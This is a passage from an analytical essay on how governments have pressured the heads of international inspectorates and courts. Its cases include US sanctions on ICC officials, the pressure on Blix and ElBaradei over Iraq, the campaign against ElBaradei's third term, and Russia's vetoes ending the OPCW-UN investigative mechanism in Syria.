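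On 18 August 2026 the administration also sanctioned the court's president, Tomoko Akane of Japan, and a senior trial lawyer, Abdoulaye Seye of Senegal. The order freezes any of their assets that are in the United States or come into contact with its financial system (Lee (2026), in *US hits ICC president and senior prosecutor with sanctions*). Akane at least holds a public office with some political weight. Seye's case is the more worrying precedent for an inspectorate, because a state that sanctioned lawyers, chemists or team leaders could frighten the people who prepare the findings without sanctioning the head.

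The United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court itself on 9 October. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said, "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC" (Lee's *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions* (2026)). The Treasury also issued four licences that limit the sanctions. One lets the court keep operating for 180 days, and the others exempt its computer services, its pension plan and matters concerning its detainees. The State Department said the 180 days were meant to give the court's members time to show "meaningful progress" on American concerns (Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026)). As with the threat to the OPCW's budget in 2002, the United States endangered the whole organisation and gave the other members a deadline to do what it wanted.

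Three of the sanctioned judges, from Canada, Uganda and Benin, sued Trump and his administration in a federal court in Manhattan in June 2026. They argue that the sanctions are meant to punish and coerce them. In October the case was still pending, and the judges were also asking the court to strike down the executive order, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*. Unlike Bustani, they are suing the government that pressured them, but they have to do it in that government's courts and under its law.

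The United States would find it harder to justify sanctions on the head of the OPCW or the IAEA than on ICC officials. It can say that it never accepted the ICC's authority, but it has joined both inspectorates and promised not to influence their staff. Such sanctions would still be no harder to impose. No international court could lift them, and being put on the same Treasury list would have the same effect on the head's bank accounts. A longer term or a stronger contract would not help the head, because banks are not bound by either.

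The other members' reaction then matters. In 2002 the European Union told Bustani to resign for the good of the OPCW. The ICC's members have so far resisted pressure from more than one great power. In November 2026 Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin, none of whose countries belongs to the court, called for it to lose jurisdiction over sitting heads of state. *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (van den Berg, 2026) reported that the court's 125 members discussed the threat at an annual meeting that usually deals with procedural matters. They did not adopt the American demands to limit whom the court may investigate.

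On 7 December, ICC member states agreed unanimously to set up a contact group of up to 11 members, including the Netherlands, to negotiate an end to the sanctions (Reuters' *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions* (2026)). The group will report every month but cannot make decisions for the membership. The 180-day period ends on 7 April 2027.

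## Pressure on Hans Blix and Mohamed ElBaradei before the Iraq war

On 15 April 2002, a week before the OPCW's members dismissed José Bustani, the Washington Post reported that a senior Pentagon official had asked the CIA to investigate Hans Blix. Blix had been running UNMOVIC since 2000, and Mohamed ElBaradei had succeeded him at the IAEA. Over the next year American officials pressed both men, first over the return of inspectors to Iraq and then over what the inspectors found there. Both men kept their posts, and neither reported finding the weapons that the American and British governments were sure Iraq had. The two countries still invaded in March 2003.

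### What Resolution 1441 asked for

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1441* (2002), adopted unanimously on 8 November, declared Iraq in "material breach" of its disarmament obligations and gave it "a final opportunity" to comply. Iraq had to declare its weapons programmes by 8 December and cooperate immediately, unconditionally and actively. Inspectors were to return within 45 days and update the Council 60 days after that. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1441* (2002), they could now stop traffic around a site and question anyone they chose, inside or outside Iraq, without Iraqi officials present.

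UNMOVIC and the IAEA divided the work as before, with the IAEA responsible only for the nuclear programme. They shared aircraft and a headquarters in Baghdad, and sometimes lent each other experts. The Council "instructs" UNMOVIC to resume inspections but only "requests" the IAEA to do so, presumably because the IAEA answers to its own Board.

The resolution required Iraq to cooperate as well as disarm, so Iraq could fail to comply even if it had no banned weapons. It was unclear who would decide the consequences of failing. According to the UN record, the American representative said on the day of the vote that nothing in the text prevented a state from defending itself or enforcing UN resolutions.

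### The reports from January to March

Inspections resumed on 27 November 2002 and ended when the UN withdrew its staff on 17 March 2003. The totals in the last row come from the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*, and the earlier counts from the two inspectorates.

| Reported on | UNMOVIC | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January | About 300 inspections at more than 230 sites | 139 inspections at 106 sites |
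| 14 February | More than 400 at more than 300 sites | |
| 28 February (UNMOVIC) and 7 March (IAEA) | More than 550 | 218 at 141 sites |
| Whole period | 731 at 411 sites | 237 at 148 sites |

On 9 January Blix said that his inspectors had not found a "smoking gun" (quoted in Sanctions and Security's *UN Weapons Inspections in Iraq*, 2003). His update of 27 January, *An Update on Inspection* (Blix, 2003), was much harder on Iraq. He told the Council that Iraq did not appear to have genuinely accepted disarmament, "not even today". Iraq had said that it used 19,500 chemical bombs in its war with Iran, but an Iraqi air force document put the number at 13,000. That left 6,500 bombs, holding about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent, unaccounted for. Iraq had no convincing evidence that it had destroyed its anthrax. It had also resubmitted an old document with the pages renumbered and without the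 table that showed an import of bacterial growth media. All 11 people UNMOVIC had asked for private interviews had refused.

Blix also reported that Iraq had let inspectors into every site they wanted to see, and promptly in all cases but one. He said UNMOVIC assumed nothing about whether banned weapons existed.

ElBaradei told the Council the same day that the IAEA had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. In the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, he added that a few more months of inspections would be "a valuable investment in peace" because they could help to avoid a war. This was policy advice, and it gave critics a fair reason to ask whether he was only reporting facts.

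Colin Powell presented American intelligence to the Council on 5 February. Blix replied nine days later in *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003* (Blix, 2003). He said that UNMOVIC had found no weapons of mass destruction, "only a small number of empty chemical munitions", but that many items remained unaccounted for. He questioned one of Powell's examples, two satellite images that supposedly showed Iraq clearing a munitions depot before an inspection. He said the images had been taken weeks apart and the movement could just as easily have been routine. He also ruled against Iraq on its Al Samoud 2 missile. Experts from several countries had unanimously concluded that it could fly farther than the permitted 150 kilometres.

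UNMOVIC's *Twelfth Quarterly Report of the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission* (2003), dated 28 February, called the disarmament results so far "very limited". On 7 March, Blix reported in *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC* (2003) that Iraq had begun destroying the missiles, 34 by then, and was digging up bombs it said it had destroyed in 1991. Inspectors had found no evidence of mobile biological laboratories or underground weapons plants. But he said that steps taken three or four months after the resolution could not count as "immediate" cooperation. He thought the main remaining tasks would take months, rather than weeks or years.

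### How the IAEA tested the tubes and the Niger documents

Iraq had tried to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminium tubes, 81 millimetres in diameter. The American government believed they were for centrifuges, the fast-spinning cylinders that enrich uranium, but Iraq said they were for copies of a conventional rocket. IAEA inspectors visited rocket factories and storage sites, took samples of the tubes, interviewed staff and read the contracts. ElBaradei also brought in international experts on making centrifuges.

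The inspectors used design papers, purchase records and committee minutes to find out why the specifications for a simple rocket were so exact and kept changing. Before 1987, Iraqi engineers had set the tolerances by measuring a few imported rockets. Their copies worked badly, the project stalled repeatedly, and each new committee changed the specifications. The IAEA concluded that the tubes were probably not meant for centrifuges, and that Iraq was very unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them that way. ElBaradei had said in January that trying to buy the tubes breached UN sanctions whatever their purpose.

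The uranium claim rested on documents that appeared to record a sale by Niger to Iraq between 1999 and 2001. On 27 January ElBaradei told the Council that he did not have enough information on Iraq's alleged uranium purchases and would like more. President Bush made the allegation in his State of the Union address the next day.

IAEA staff compared the documents' form, contents and signatures with genuine letters from Niger's government. They also questioned the governments of Iraq and Niger, which both denied any deal. Iraq suggested that an official's tour of several African countries in February 1999 might have started the story. In the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq: An Update*, delivered on 7 March, ElBaradei announced that the documents were "not authentic" and that outside experts agreed. The agency's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003)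 called them forged, but added that this did not rule out the possibility that Iraq had sought uranium in some other way.

According to a Washington Post report relayed by Democracy Now!, the forgers had made crude mistakes, such as giving names and titles that did not match the officials in office at the time. "We fell for it," an American official said. But the Office of the Vice President's *CIA Paper on Purported Iraq-Niger Uranium Deal* (2003) shows that the CIA had warned in February 2002 that its information on the contract came from a single foreign service and lacked crucial details. State Department analysts had called the claim "highly dubious". ElBaradei was contradicting the White House on a claim that some US government analysts had doubted for a year.

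### The pressure and the evidence for it

The public attacks are the best documented. In August 2002 Vice-President Dick Cheney said there was "a great danger" that inspections would provide "false comfort", according to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war. When an interviewer said three days before the invasion that the IAEA had found no Iraqi nuclear programme, Cheney replied that he and the CIA disagreed, and added, "I think Mr. ElBaradei frankly is wrong" (Consortium News' *VIPS on Dick Cheney* (2025)). Nine days earlier, ElBaradei had explained how his staff tested the tubes and the documents. Cheney was entitled to disagree in public, but in the quoted exchange he did not point to a mistake in either test.

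The CIA review of Blix is nearly as well established. Pincus and Lynch (2002) reported in *Wolfowitz Had CIA* that Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, had asked the CIA to examine Blix's years at the IAEA. Donald Rumsfeld, Wolfowitz's superior, did not dispute the story and said he made such requests "15 times a day", according to The Independent's *Bush hardliners order CIA to report on UN*. The CIA replied in late January 2002 that Blix had inspected Iraq's declared nuclear plants "fully within the parameters he could operate".

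The purpose of the review is less certain. An unnamed former State Department official said Wolfowitz "hit the ceiling" because the CIA had not given him enough to undermine Blix. An administration official, also unnamed, denied that Wolfowitz had reacted angrily and said he had found the CIA's assessment of Blix lukewarm. The National Security Archive (2010), a private research institute in Washington, describes the request as a check on whether Blix was a security risk. The Post's account is more convincing because it was written at the time and quotes a conclusion about Blix's performance. That performance was a legitimate subject for questions, since the IAEA under Blix had missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme before 1991. But intelligence agencies do not normally review the performance of UN officials, and Kofi Annan called the inquiry tantamount to intimidation, according to Scoop's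 *Spying On UN Sec. General Part Of Larger Campaign*.

Cheney also warned the two heads in private. Both met him at the White House on 30 October 2002, as CNN (2002) reported that day. In his memoir, ElBaradei recalls Cheney saying that the United States would work with the inspectors but was also "ready to discredit the inspections in order to disarm Iraq". The American Prospect (2011) and Open's *The Lies of Nations* both quote the warning from that memoir, so they do not corroborate it independently. The quotation depends on ElBaradei's memory, and he published it more than eight years after the meeting, when Cheney had already publicly attacked him. It is consistent with Cheney's August speech and his later conduct. Blix said in 2004 that Cheney had been his chief opponent in the administration and "disdainful" of inspections (VOA).

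Blix's most serious complaint was about pressure over the wording of his reports. In June 2003 he told the Guardian that his relations with the United States had mostly been good, but that towards the end the administration "leaned on us" to use more damning language. Leopold quotes the interview in *Wolfowitz Sought To Undermine Blix*. Blix was recalling recent events first-hand, but he was also defending his record. If the pressure came when he said it did, it failed, because his harshest speech was on 27 January and his tone softened in February and March as Iraq did more to cooperate. He also complained of a smear campaign by Pentagon hawks. Dawn listed John Bolton, who had run the campaign against Bustani, among the hardliners who distrusted UNMOVIC.

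American officials also wanted the inspectors to interview Iraqi scientists abroad, where Iraq could not listen in. It is hard to call this improper, since the Council had already given the inspectors that power to use at their discretion, and both heads came to see its value. By the end, only 14 of the 54 people whom inspectors asked for private interviews had agreed, and on 7 March Blix and ElBaradei each said they would soon request interviews outside Iraq. The IAEA had settled the arrangements, including guarantees of asylum, when the war intervened.

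The bugging claims are the weakest. *Scoop* links alleged spying on Annan to the campaign against Blix, but even if someone bugged Annan, that would not show that anyone bugged the inspectors.

Iraq also pressured the inspectors. Its officials accused them of asking questions for foreign intelligence services, and demonstrators gathered outside their offices and at the sites they visited. Blix told the Council that such protests were unlikely in Iraq without official encouragement.

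### The American and British case

Washington and London had good reasons to doubt inspectors if they cleared Iraq. The IAEA had played down signs of Iraq's secret nuclear work until after the Gulf War, as The New York Review of Books recounts. In the 1990s Iraq turned inspections into what Blix called a game of "hide and seek", then kept inspectors out for almost four years. A Department of Defense briefing (2001) described UNMOVIC as weaker than its predecessor and argued that even the most intrusive inspections could only hinder Iraq's weapons programmes. These doubts concerned inspection as a method as well as the people in charge of it.

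Blix's reports supported part of the American case. John Negroponte, the American ambassador to the UN, told reporters on 9 January that Iraq's declaration was a deliberate attempt to deceive by omission. He said Iraq had to prove that it had disarmed, and inspectors did not have to prove that it hadn't (UN News, *Security Council voices full backing for work of UN arms inspectors*, 2003). Blix largely agreed about the burden of proof, telling the Council in February that it was not the inspectors' task to find the missing evidence. He and ElBaradei both thought that outside pressure had helped to make Iraq more cooperative, and the United States used the same argument to justify keeping an army on Iraq's border.

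The White House's argument was weak because it treated unaccounted-for weapons as hidden. On 27 January its spokesman noted that inspectors had found 16 chemical warheads in eight weeks, out of some 30,000 that Iraq had once possessed. At that rate, he said, they would need almost 300 years to find the rest (White House 2003). His arithmetic is right, but he assumed that the rest still existed. Blix's statements never supported that assumption, which the inspectors had gone to Iraq to test.

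Iraq may also have been unable to prove that it had destroyed its weapons, because it had destroyed stocks in 1991 without keeping records, according to The New York Review of Books. Iraqi experts proposed measuring the anthrax and chemicals that they said they had poured into the ground, but UNMOVIC's specialists doubted that this could work after so many years.

### What investigators found after the invasion

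After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team headed by David Kay and then Charles Duelfer, searched the country with access to captured officials and archives. In 2004 it reported that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons when the war began, apart from a few old munitions. It also concluded that Saddam Hussein had hoped to restart some programmes once sanctions ended, an intention that inspections of factories and depots could hardly have revealed.

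ElBaradei's finding held up almost completely, and so did Blix's main finding. In his *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council* (June 2003), Blix said that UNMOVIC had at no time found evidence of continued or resumed weapons programmes. Where he had been too suspicious of Iraq, his error favoured its accusers. In January he had spoken of "strong indications" that Iraq kept some anthrax after 1991, but the Survey Group judged that Iraq had probably destroyed its remaining biological agent in 1991 and 1992.

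A commission appointed by President Bush reached a similar verdict on the newest American claims, about African uranium, mobile laboratories and pilotless aircraft. According to Linzer (2005), in *Panel*, it found that UN inspectors had tested and disproved each claim before the war. That is too strong for the laboratories and the aircraft, because on 7 March Blix had said only that he had no evidence of mobile laboratories so far and that work on the aircraft was continuing.

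Danner (2005), in *The Secret Way to War*, asks what would have happened if the UN inspectors had been allowed to prove what Kay's team proved later. The answer is fairly clear for nuclear weapons, because the IAEA expected to give the Council credible assurance within another two to three months. Blix might never have managed the same for chemical and biological weapons, because more inspections would not have recreated the missing records. He reported "little progress" on the unanswered questions after more than 730 inspections, according to Aita (2003), in *Blix Says U.N. Weapons Inspections "Produced Little" Prior to War*.

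### An independent finding and an effective one

Inspectors are independent if they would report a finding whichever government it hurt, and effective if their findings change what governments do. Blix and ElBaradei were independent in this sense. They contradicted the United States on the aluminum tubes, the uranium and the satellite images, and they contradicted Iraq on its missiles, its declaration and its treatment of witnesses.

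It helped that both men showed the Council how they had reached their conclusions, so a critic had to dispute the evidence as well as the person. On the missiles, tubes and documents, they also had the support of outside experts. Removing Blix would have been harder than removing Bustani, because there was no conference to vote him out and any permanent member could have vetoed a successor. (The United States did later try to deny ElBaradei a third term.)

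The findings could not prevent the war because nothing obliged the United States to wait for them. A report of Iraqi non-cooperation could have had automatic consequences, but no resolution gave similar force to a report that inspectors had found nothing. According to the UN record of the Council's debate on 7 March, after hearing the same two reports, some members wanted more time for inspections, while others argued that Iraq had acted only under threat of force.

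The National Security Archive found no sign in the declassified records that senior American officials had seriously considered an alternative to war. Those records are incomplete, but they fit the way the administration treated the inspections. The inspectors had found nothing banned at several of the suspect sites about which governments had given them intelligence. A government still deciding whether to go to war would have had reason to question its intelligence. Blix told the Council that he would rather have twice as much good information about sites than twice as many inspectors.

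The findings may still have made the war harder to defend politically. The United States and Britain never obtained a resolution authorising the invasion, and it would have been easier to get one if Blix had reported hidden weapons or ElBaradei had accepted the Niger documents as genuine. The size of this effect is uncertain because France, Russia and China had their own reasons to object. The IAEA sent the Council its programme for the remaining work on 20 March, three days after its inspectors had left Iraq.

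## The United States campaign against ElBaradei's third term

Mohamed ElBaradei's second term at the IAEA ran until 30 November 2005. He had contradicted the White House over Iraq, and his inspectors were now investigating Iran. From September 2004 the United States tried to stop the Board from giving him a third term, but gave up in June 2005, four days before the Board reappointed him by consensus.

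A government that wants to remove an inspectorate head can oppose his renewal more easily than it can force a dismissal like José Bustani's. Opposing renewal requires no charges or special session, and at the IAEA the head's supporters have to find the two-thirds majority. While he seeks renewal, the head is still signing reports about some of the states whose votes he needs, and even if he ignores his own interest in pleasing them, he cannot easily prove it.

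### The two-term principle and the search for a rival

Washington said it was defending the principle that heads of UN organisations should serve no more than two terms, a position held by the Geneva Group, an informal club of the largest donors to the UN system. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, called this a good rule in September 2004 but conceded that organisations had ignored it "more often than not". ElBaradei's two predecessors had served for 20 and 16 years. An official who explained the American position to the press that month said ElBaradei had done "a very good job". Japan, itself a member of the Geneva Group, was willing to make an exception for him, according to AFP's *UN nuclear chief seeking third term as new IAEA board meets* (2004).

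The principle became harder to believe in December, when Linzer (2004) reported in *IAEA Leader's Phone Tapped* that the administration had intercepted dozens of ElBaradei's calls with Iranian diplomats and was searching them for material to use against him. Three officials who had read the transcripts said they contained no evidence of wrongdoing. Some of their colleagues thought the calls showed bias because he had tried to help Iran through a diplomatic crisis, while others saw only ordinary telephone diplomacy. Officials also told Linzer that recent anonymous accusations against ElBaradei were part of an organised campaign. One accusation was that he had hidden damaging details about Iran from the Board, but the accusers offered no evidence. Linzer's sources were all anonymous too, but their account is more credible because it embarrassed the government they worked for.

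The eavesdropping surprised few people. Gary Samore, a former adviser to President Clinton, said he would have been shocked if the United States had not been taping the calls. But he expected the story to make other countries less willing to join the American effort, and a European diplomat said it "only reinforces ElBaradei" (Dawn).

The State Department had meanwhile been looking for a rival. Its favourite was Alexander Downer, Australia's foreign minister, who refused to run against ElBaradei. It also considered two South Koreans and a Brazilian, but the IAEA was investigating nuclear work in both countries. Two Japanese diplomats apparently declined. One of them, Ambassador Yukio Takasu, had said in September that Japan could accept an exception to the two-term rule. "You can't beat somebody with nobody," an American policymaker told Linzer, adding that the administration would try anyway.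 When nominations closed on 31 December, ElBaradei was the only candidate.

Pomper's *ElBaradei Unopposed for Third Term* reports that, according to some diplomats, the uncertainty had also delayed the appointment of a new deputy for safeguards, the official who runs inspections. The incumbent had to keep extending his stay.

In April 2005 the developing countries on the Board called a meeting to advance ElBaradei's reappointment. The United States openly opposed it there because of his views on Iran and prewar Iraq, according to Fox News' *IAEA Postpones Vote After U.S. Opposition*, and the Board postponed its decision until June. The United States seemed to be his only opponent among the 35 members (JURIST's *IAEA postpones decision on ElBaradei reappointment after US voices opposition*).

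John Bolton, who had run the campaign against Bustani, was also the main force behind this one. Powell's former chief of staff, Lawrence Wilkerson, told Senate staff in May that Bolton had "overstepped his bounds" and gone out of his way to "bad-mouth" ElBaradei (Pomper, in *ElBaradei Set to Win Third Term*). A senator also raised an allegation that Bolton had kept his superiors from learning how little foreign support the effort had. The majority report in *The Nomination of John R. Bolton* (Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, 2005) called the allegation unsubstantiated but acknowledged that nobody had investigated it.

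At a meeting in London in early June, European officials urged their American counterparts to end the dispute. Condoleezza Rice, who had succeeded Powell, met ElBaradei for half an hour on 9 June. Her spokesman then announced that the United States still believed in a two-term limit but would "join the consensus" (U.S. Department of State's *United States Now Supports Re-election of IAEA Director* (2005)). The Board reappointed ElBaradei on 13 June, and the General Conference approved the decision in September.

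### Why Washington could not find twelve votes

Reappointment required two-thirds of the votes cast, so if all 35 governors voted, the United States and 11 others could block ElBaradei. Every three abstentions would have reduced the number of opposing votes needed by one.

| Abstentions | Votes needed to block | Partners the United States needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 11 |
| 5 | 11 | 10 |
| 10 | 9 | 8 |
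| 20 | 6 | 5 |
| 33 | 1 | 0 |

On paper, blocking ElBaradei's third term was easier than removing Bustani, which had taken two-thirds of the votes cast. But in 2002 a government that wanted to avoid a quarrel could abstain and let the American motion pass. In Vienna it took about three abstentions to make up for one missing vote against ElBaradei, so the United States needed governments that would actually oppose him.

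China and the developing countries of the G-77 supported him. In the 2009 contest, the candidate most developing countries preferred won 14 votes in the first ballot. If the 2005 Board was divided roughly the same way, Washington had to find the 12 votes it needed among about 21 governments, including its own. France and Germany openly backed ElBaradei and Britain was reluctant to oppose him, which left about 18. By June, diplomats were saying that none of the other 34 members supported the American position, according to AFP's *ElBaradei Re-Elected By Consensus As UN Nuclear Chief* (2005).

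Blocking ElBaradei's third term would only have reopened nominations (IAEA). A new candidate would also have needed a two-thirds majority, and the governments that had just voted for ElBaradei could have rejected anyone they considered Washington's choice.

Nuclear Engineering International attributed the outcome to the lack of a serious rival and the risk of changing heads during the Iran crisis. No serious rival emerged partly because possible candidates stayed out once important Board members had declared for ElBaradei. The lack of a rival still hurt the American effort, because a government that voted against him could not know who would replace him.

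Because of Iraq, the two-term argument persuaded few governments. Many Board members accepted such a limit in theory but would not impose it on ElBaradei (RFE/RL's *El-Baradei Set For Third Term As IAEA Chief* (2005)). Even Britain, which had joined the invasion, seemed unwilling to take part in what looked like revenge for his findings. Samore said many had considered Bustani a poor manager, whereas ElBaradei was doing a good job and had been "right about Iraq".

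The Iran talks were probably the Europeans' main reason for supporting ElBaradei. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Tehran, which had suspended uranium enrichment in November 2004, and the IAEA was verifying the suspension. ElBaradei also favoured a negotiated solution, so his European supporters were protecting their own policy as well as his independence. Had they wanted a tougher line on Iran, the United States might have come much closer to 12 votes.

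Governments had reasonable grounds to oppose ElBaradei's renewal. David Albright, a weapons analyst who had also challenged the American claims about Iraq, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 2011 that ElBaradei underplayed evidence of Iranian work on nuclear weapons, and that the IAEA discussed it more openly after he left. ElBaradei also took public positions on how governments should resolve the crisis. He did not want to be "a technician fixing cameras", as Reid quotes him in *The Man from Vienna*. But American officials relied on a seldom-observed rule and anonymous accusations, which made their legitimate concerns harder to hear. John Wolf, a senior State Department official until June 2004, told Linzer that campaigns others saw as "spiteful" had this effect.

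### The alleged bargain over Iran

Just before the meeting with Rice, an American official said Washington would drop its objections "under certain conditions", namely that ElBaradei "get tougher on Iran". A European diplomat also said the United States wanted something in return. Lewis (2005), in *Washington Wavers on ElBaradei*, quotes both and dismisses the conditions as an attempt to save face. Another American official had admitted that ElBaradei would "win either way", so he had little reason to make concessions for American support.

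ElBaradei said that he and Rice had not discussed his election. Rice's spokesman was vague, saying that ElBaradei "understands clearly where we are on the issue" (Fox News).

His statements about Iran are better evidence, and they were about as critical on the day of his reappointment as they had been in February. In February he had said that Iran had "cheated" and breached its safeguards obligations, but that governments had to decide whether to send the case to the Security Council. On the day of his reappointment, he said he would tell the Board that Iran had kept to the suspension and helped inspectors reach nuclear sites, but that the IAEA still needed information about the extent of Iran's centrifuge programme.

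ElBaradei did not become noticeably tougher on Iran later either. In May 2006, after another meeting with Rice, he said he hoped the United States would eventually join the talks with Iran (RFE/RL (2006)). By Reid's account, Rice objected that ElBaradei was harder on the United States than on Iran. Albright also criticized him for being too lenient. He may have privately promised Rice to change his tone, but there is no sign of this in his public record.

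The campaign may instead have hardened his attitude to Washington. In his memoir, ElBaradei says he sought the third term to stand up "against U.S. bullying" (Los Angeles Times' *Book review* (2011)). He wrote this years later and may have embellished it. But if the account is true, his motive gave outsiders a reason to wonder whether he was neutral between the United States and the countries it accused. Anyone who suspected him of favouring Iran would have given less weight to his reassuring reports, even if they were accurate.

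### Two terms, unlimited terms or one long term

The OPCW limits its head to two four-year terms, which allows one renewal. In the fourth year, the head has to fear that a minority of members will block that renewal. In the eighth year, the members have no further term to offer, although the head may want their help in getting another job. If the IAEA had had this rule, ElBaradei would have had no renewal at stake when he reported on Iraq in 2003, because he was already in his second term. *Selection and Conditions of Service of Executive Heads in the United Nations* (Zahran, Fall and Roman-Morey, 2009) recommends at most two terms of up to five years each throughout the UN system, which would keep the renewal halfway through.

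Members of the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, a seven-member court for trade disputes, could also serve two four-year terms. In 2016 the United States blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang of South Korea, citing his part in decisions it disagreed with (Good Authority). Reappointment required consensus, so one objection was enough to block it. Law360's *US Is Correct In Blocking WTO Appellate Body Appointment* (2016) defended the decision and noted that many people did not regard reappointment as a right. Former members of the court warned that tying reappointment to a member's decisions would cast doubt on the impartiality of the whole body (ASIL). The warning applies equally to inspectors, because the losing side must be able to believe their findings too.

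With unlimited renewal, as at the IAEA, the head faces the same temptation every four years. The members can never be sure that a term is the last, because a head who promises to leave can change his mind, as Yukiya Amano did. But a long-serving head can build a reputation and a following that make him hard to remove, which helped ElBaradei in 2005. These would help a head less at the end of a first term, and they could equally keep a mediocre head in office.

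A head who serves a single, longer term has no renewal to gain or lose in the final year. The European Court of Human Rights provides some evidence that this matters. Its judges sit in cases against the states that nominated them, and they could seek another term until a 2010 reform made terms non-renewable, including for judges already on the court. Molbæk-Steensig and Quemy (2023), in *Judicial independence and impartiality*, found that after the change judges wrote more separate opinions criticising their own states and fewer defending them. The head of an inspectorate depends on many governments, so any one of them may have less influence, but a great power that can bring allies with it would probably still have considerable influence.

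After the dispute over Chang, some at the World Trade Organization proposed a single seven-year term (Financial Times, 2016). The United States opposed the idea because members would lose the chance to drop someone who performed badly. This is the main drawback of a single term, and it makes a fair dismissal procedure more important. Governments would also have more reason to fight over the appointment, and an inspectorate head could still need their support for a later post.

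A single seven-year term would still protect findings better than either kind of renewal. Under that rule, ElBaradei would have reported on Iraq without a renewal at stake and left at the end of November 2004. The IAEA would have had to change heads just as Iran was suspending enrichment.

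## Russia's vetoes over Syria and the OPCW's power to name perpetrators

In 2017 Russia ended the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM), which named those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The JIM's mandate had an expiry date and only the Security Council could extend it, so a single veto was enough. The United States, by contrast, had needed about 11 partners to block Mohamed ElBaradei's third term at the IAEA and could not find them. In 2018 the OPCW's members gave the task of naming perpetrators to their own secretariat, where no state has a veto.

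### From fact-finding to attribution

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, during its civil war. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission investigated reports of chemical attacks there. By February 2015 it had found, with "a high degree of confidence", that someone was repeatedly using chlorine as a weapon. Its mandate did not include identifying the attackers, as the UN Security Council acknowledged in *Resolution 2235* (2015).

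This limit let an accused government accept that an attack had happened but blame its enemies. Bashar al-Assad's government and its military backer, Russia, repeatedly accused insurgents of staging attacks to implicate Syrian forces, according to Arab News' *Syrian air force behind chemical attacks, investigation team finds*.

The Council adopted Resolution 2235 unanimously on 7 August 2015. It asked the JIM to identify, "to the greatest extent feasible", the people, groups or governments behind any attack that the Fact-Finding Mission had found certain or likely. Syria and all other parties had to give the JIM full access to places, people and materials. The JIM could use the mission's interview tapes and medical records and also gather its own evidence. But the Council set it up for only one year, with a possible extension.

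OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) summarises what the JIM found in two years. The JIM held the Syrian armed forces responsible for three attacks in 2014 and 2015, and the Syrian state for the sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017, which killed dozens of people. It blamed the Islamic State group for attacks at Marea in August 2015 and Umm Hawsh in September 2016. Only the findings against Syria tested whether the JIM could report findings that a permanent member did not want, because no government on the Council wanted to defend the Islamic State.

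### The three vetoes

The JIM's mandate was due to run out on 17 November 2017. On 24 October, two days before its report on Khan Shaykhun was due, the Council voted on a one-year renewal. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism* records the debate.

Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, first proposed adjourning until 7 November, but lost the vote 8 to 4, with 3 abstentions. He said the Council should read the report before deciding whether to renew the mandate. He also said the United States had already judged Syria guilty when it attacked a Syrian air base after Khan Shaykhun. He promised that Russia would accept "clear, incontrovertible evidence". Britain's ambassador replied that Russia was the one politicising the matter, by linking the mandate to the report. Nikki Haley, the American ambassador, said Russia wanted to find out first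 whether the report blamed its ally, according to DW.

Russia cast its veto then and twice more in November, after the JIM had blamed Syria. The table also draws on UN News' *Security Council again fails to extend panel investigating use of chemical weapons* and *Security Council fails at fresh attempt to renew panel* (2017).

| Date in 2017 | Proposal | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
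| 24 October | One more year | 11 | Russia, Bolivia | China, Kazakhstan |
| 16 November | One more year (American text) | 11 | Russia, Bolivia | China, Egypt |
| 16 November | One more year (Bolivian text, first tabled by Russia) | 4 | 7 members | 4 members |
| 17 November | 30 more days (Japanese text) | 12 | Russia, Bolivia | China |

Russia had some grounds to complain about the October vote. Its opponents knew they would lose, and Nebenzia noticed that some had brought prepared statements about the veto. Bolivia asked what purpose such a vote could serve. It is also normal for a sponsor to read an investigator's work before commissioning more.

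But waiting for the report would have made the investigators' jobs depend on how the Council received it. Uruguay's ambassador told the Council that the JIM's staff needed to know whether they would still have jobs in a month. He said a late renewal in 2016 had kept the JIM from working for six months, and that many experienced people had left. Nebenzia answered that sympathy for the staff should not concern the Council. But investigators who fear for their jobs may also soften their findings.

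Nebenzia had also said in October that Russia was ready to return to the extension once the Council had discussed the report. In November Russia could point to the Bolivian text as proof it still wanted a JIM of some kind. Its veto of the Japanese text is harder to explain, since a 30-day extension would have given the Council time for the calm discussion Nebenzia had asked for.

### The dispute over the evidence

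Russia could not yet challenge the findings on Khan Shaykhun in the October debate because the report had not come out, so it attacked the timing and the other side's motives. After the report came out, Russia's best-known complaint was that the investigators had never visited the town. They had judged that the danger of the trip outweighed what it was likely to add.

Other states also worried about the methods. Egypt voted for renewal in October but asked for better methods, visits to sites in Syria and quicker collection of evidence. Ethiopia also voted yes but warned that its vote did not endorse the coming report. Investigators who cannot reach a site have to rely on samples that other people collected, and in a civil war those people usually support one side.

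Edmond Mulet, the head of the JIM, told the Council in November that there was "sufficient evidence of a credible and reliable nature" for the findings, and that his staff had taken great care to make their methods technically and scientifically sound. But an investigator's general assurance cannot settle an argument about his own methods. Hans Blix and ElBaradei had been more persuasive over Iraq when they explained individual tests to the Council.

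The Council had told the JIM to identify perpetrators as far as was feasible, but Russia wanted evidence that nobody could dispute. Few investigations in a war zone could meet that standard, so a government that insists on it can reject almost any finding without showing a mistake.

### How an expiry date helps the accused

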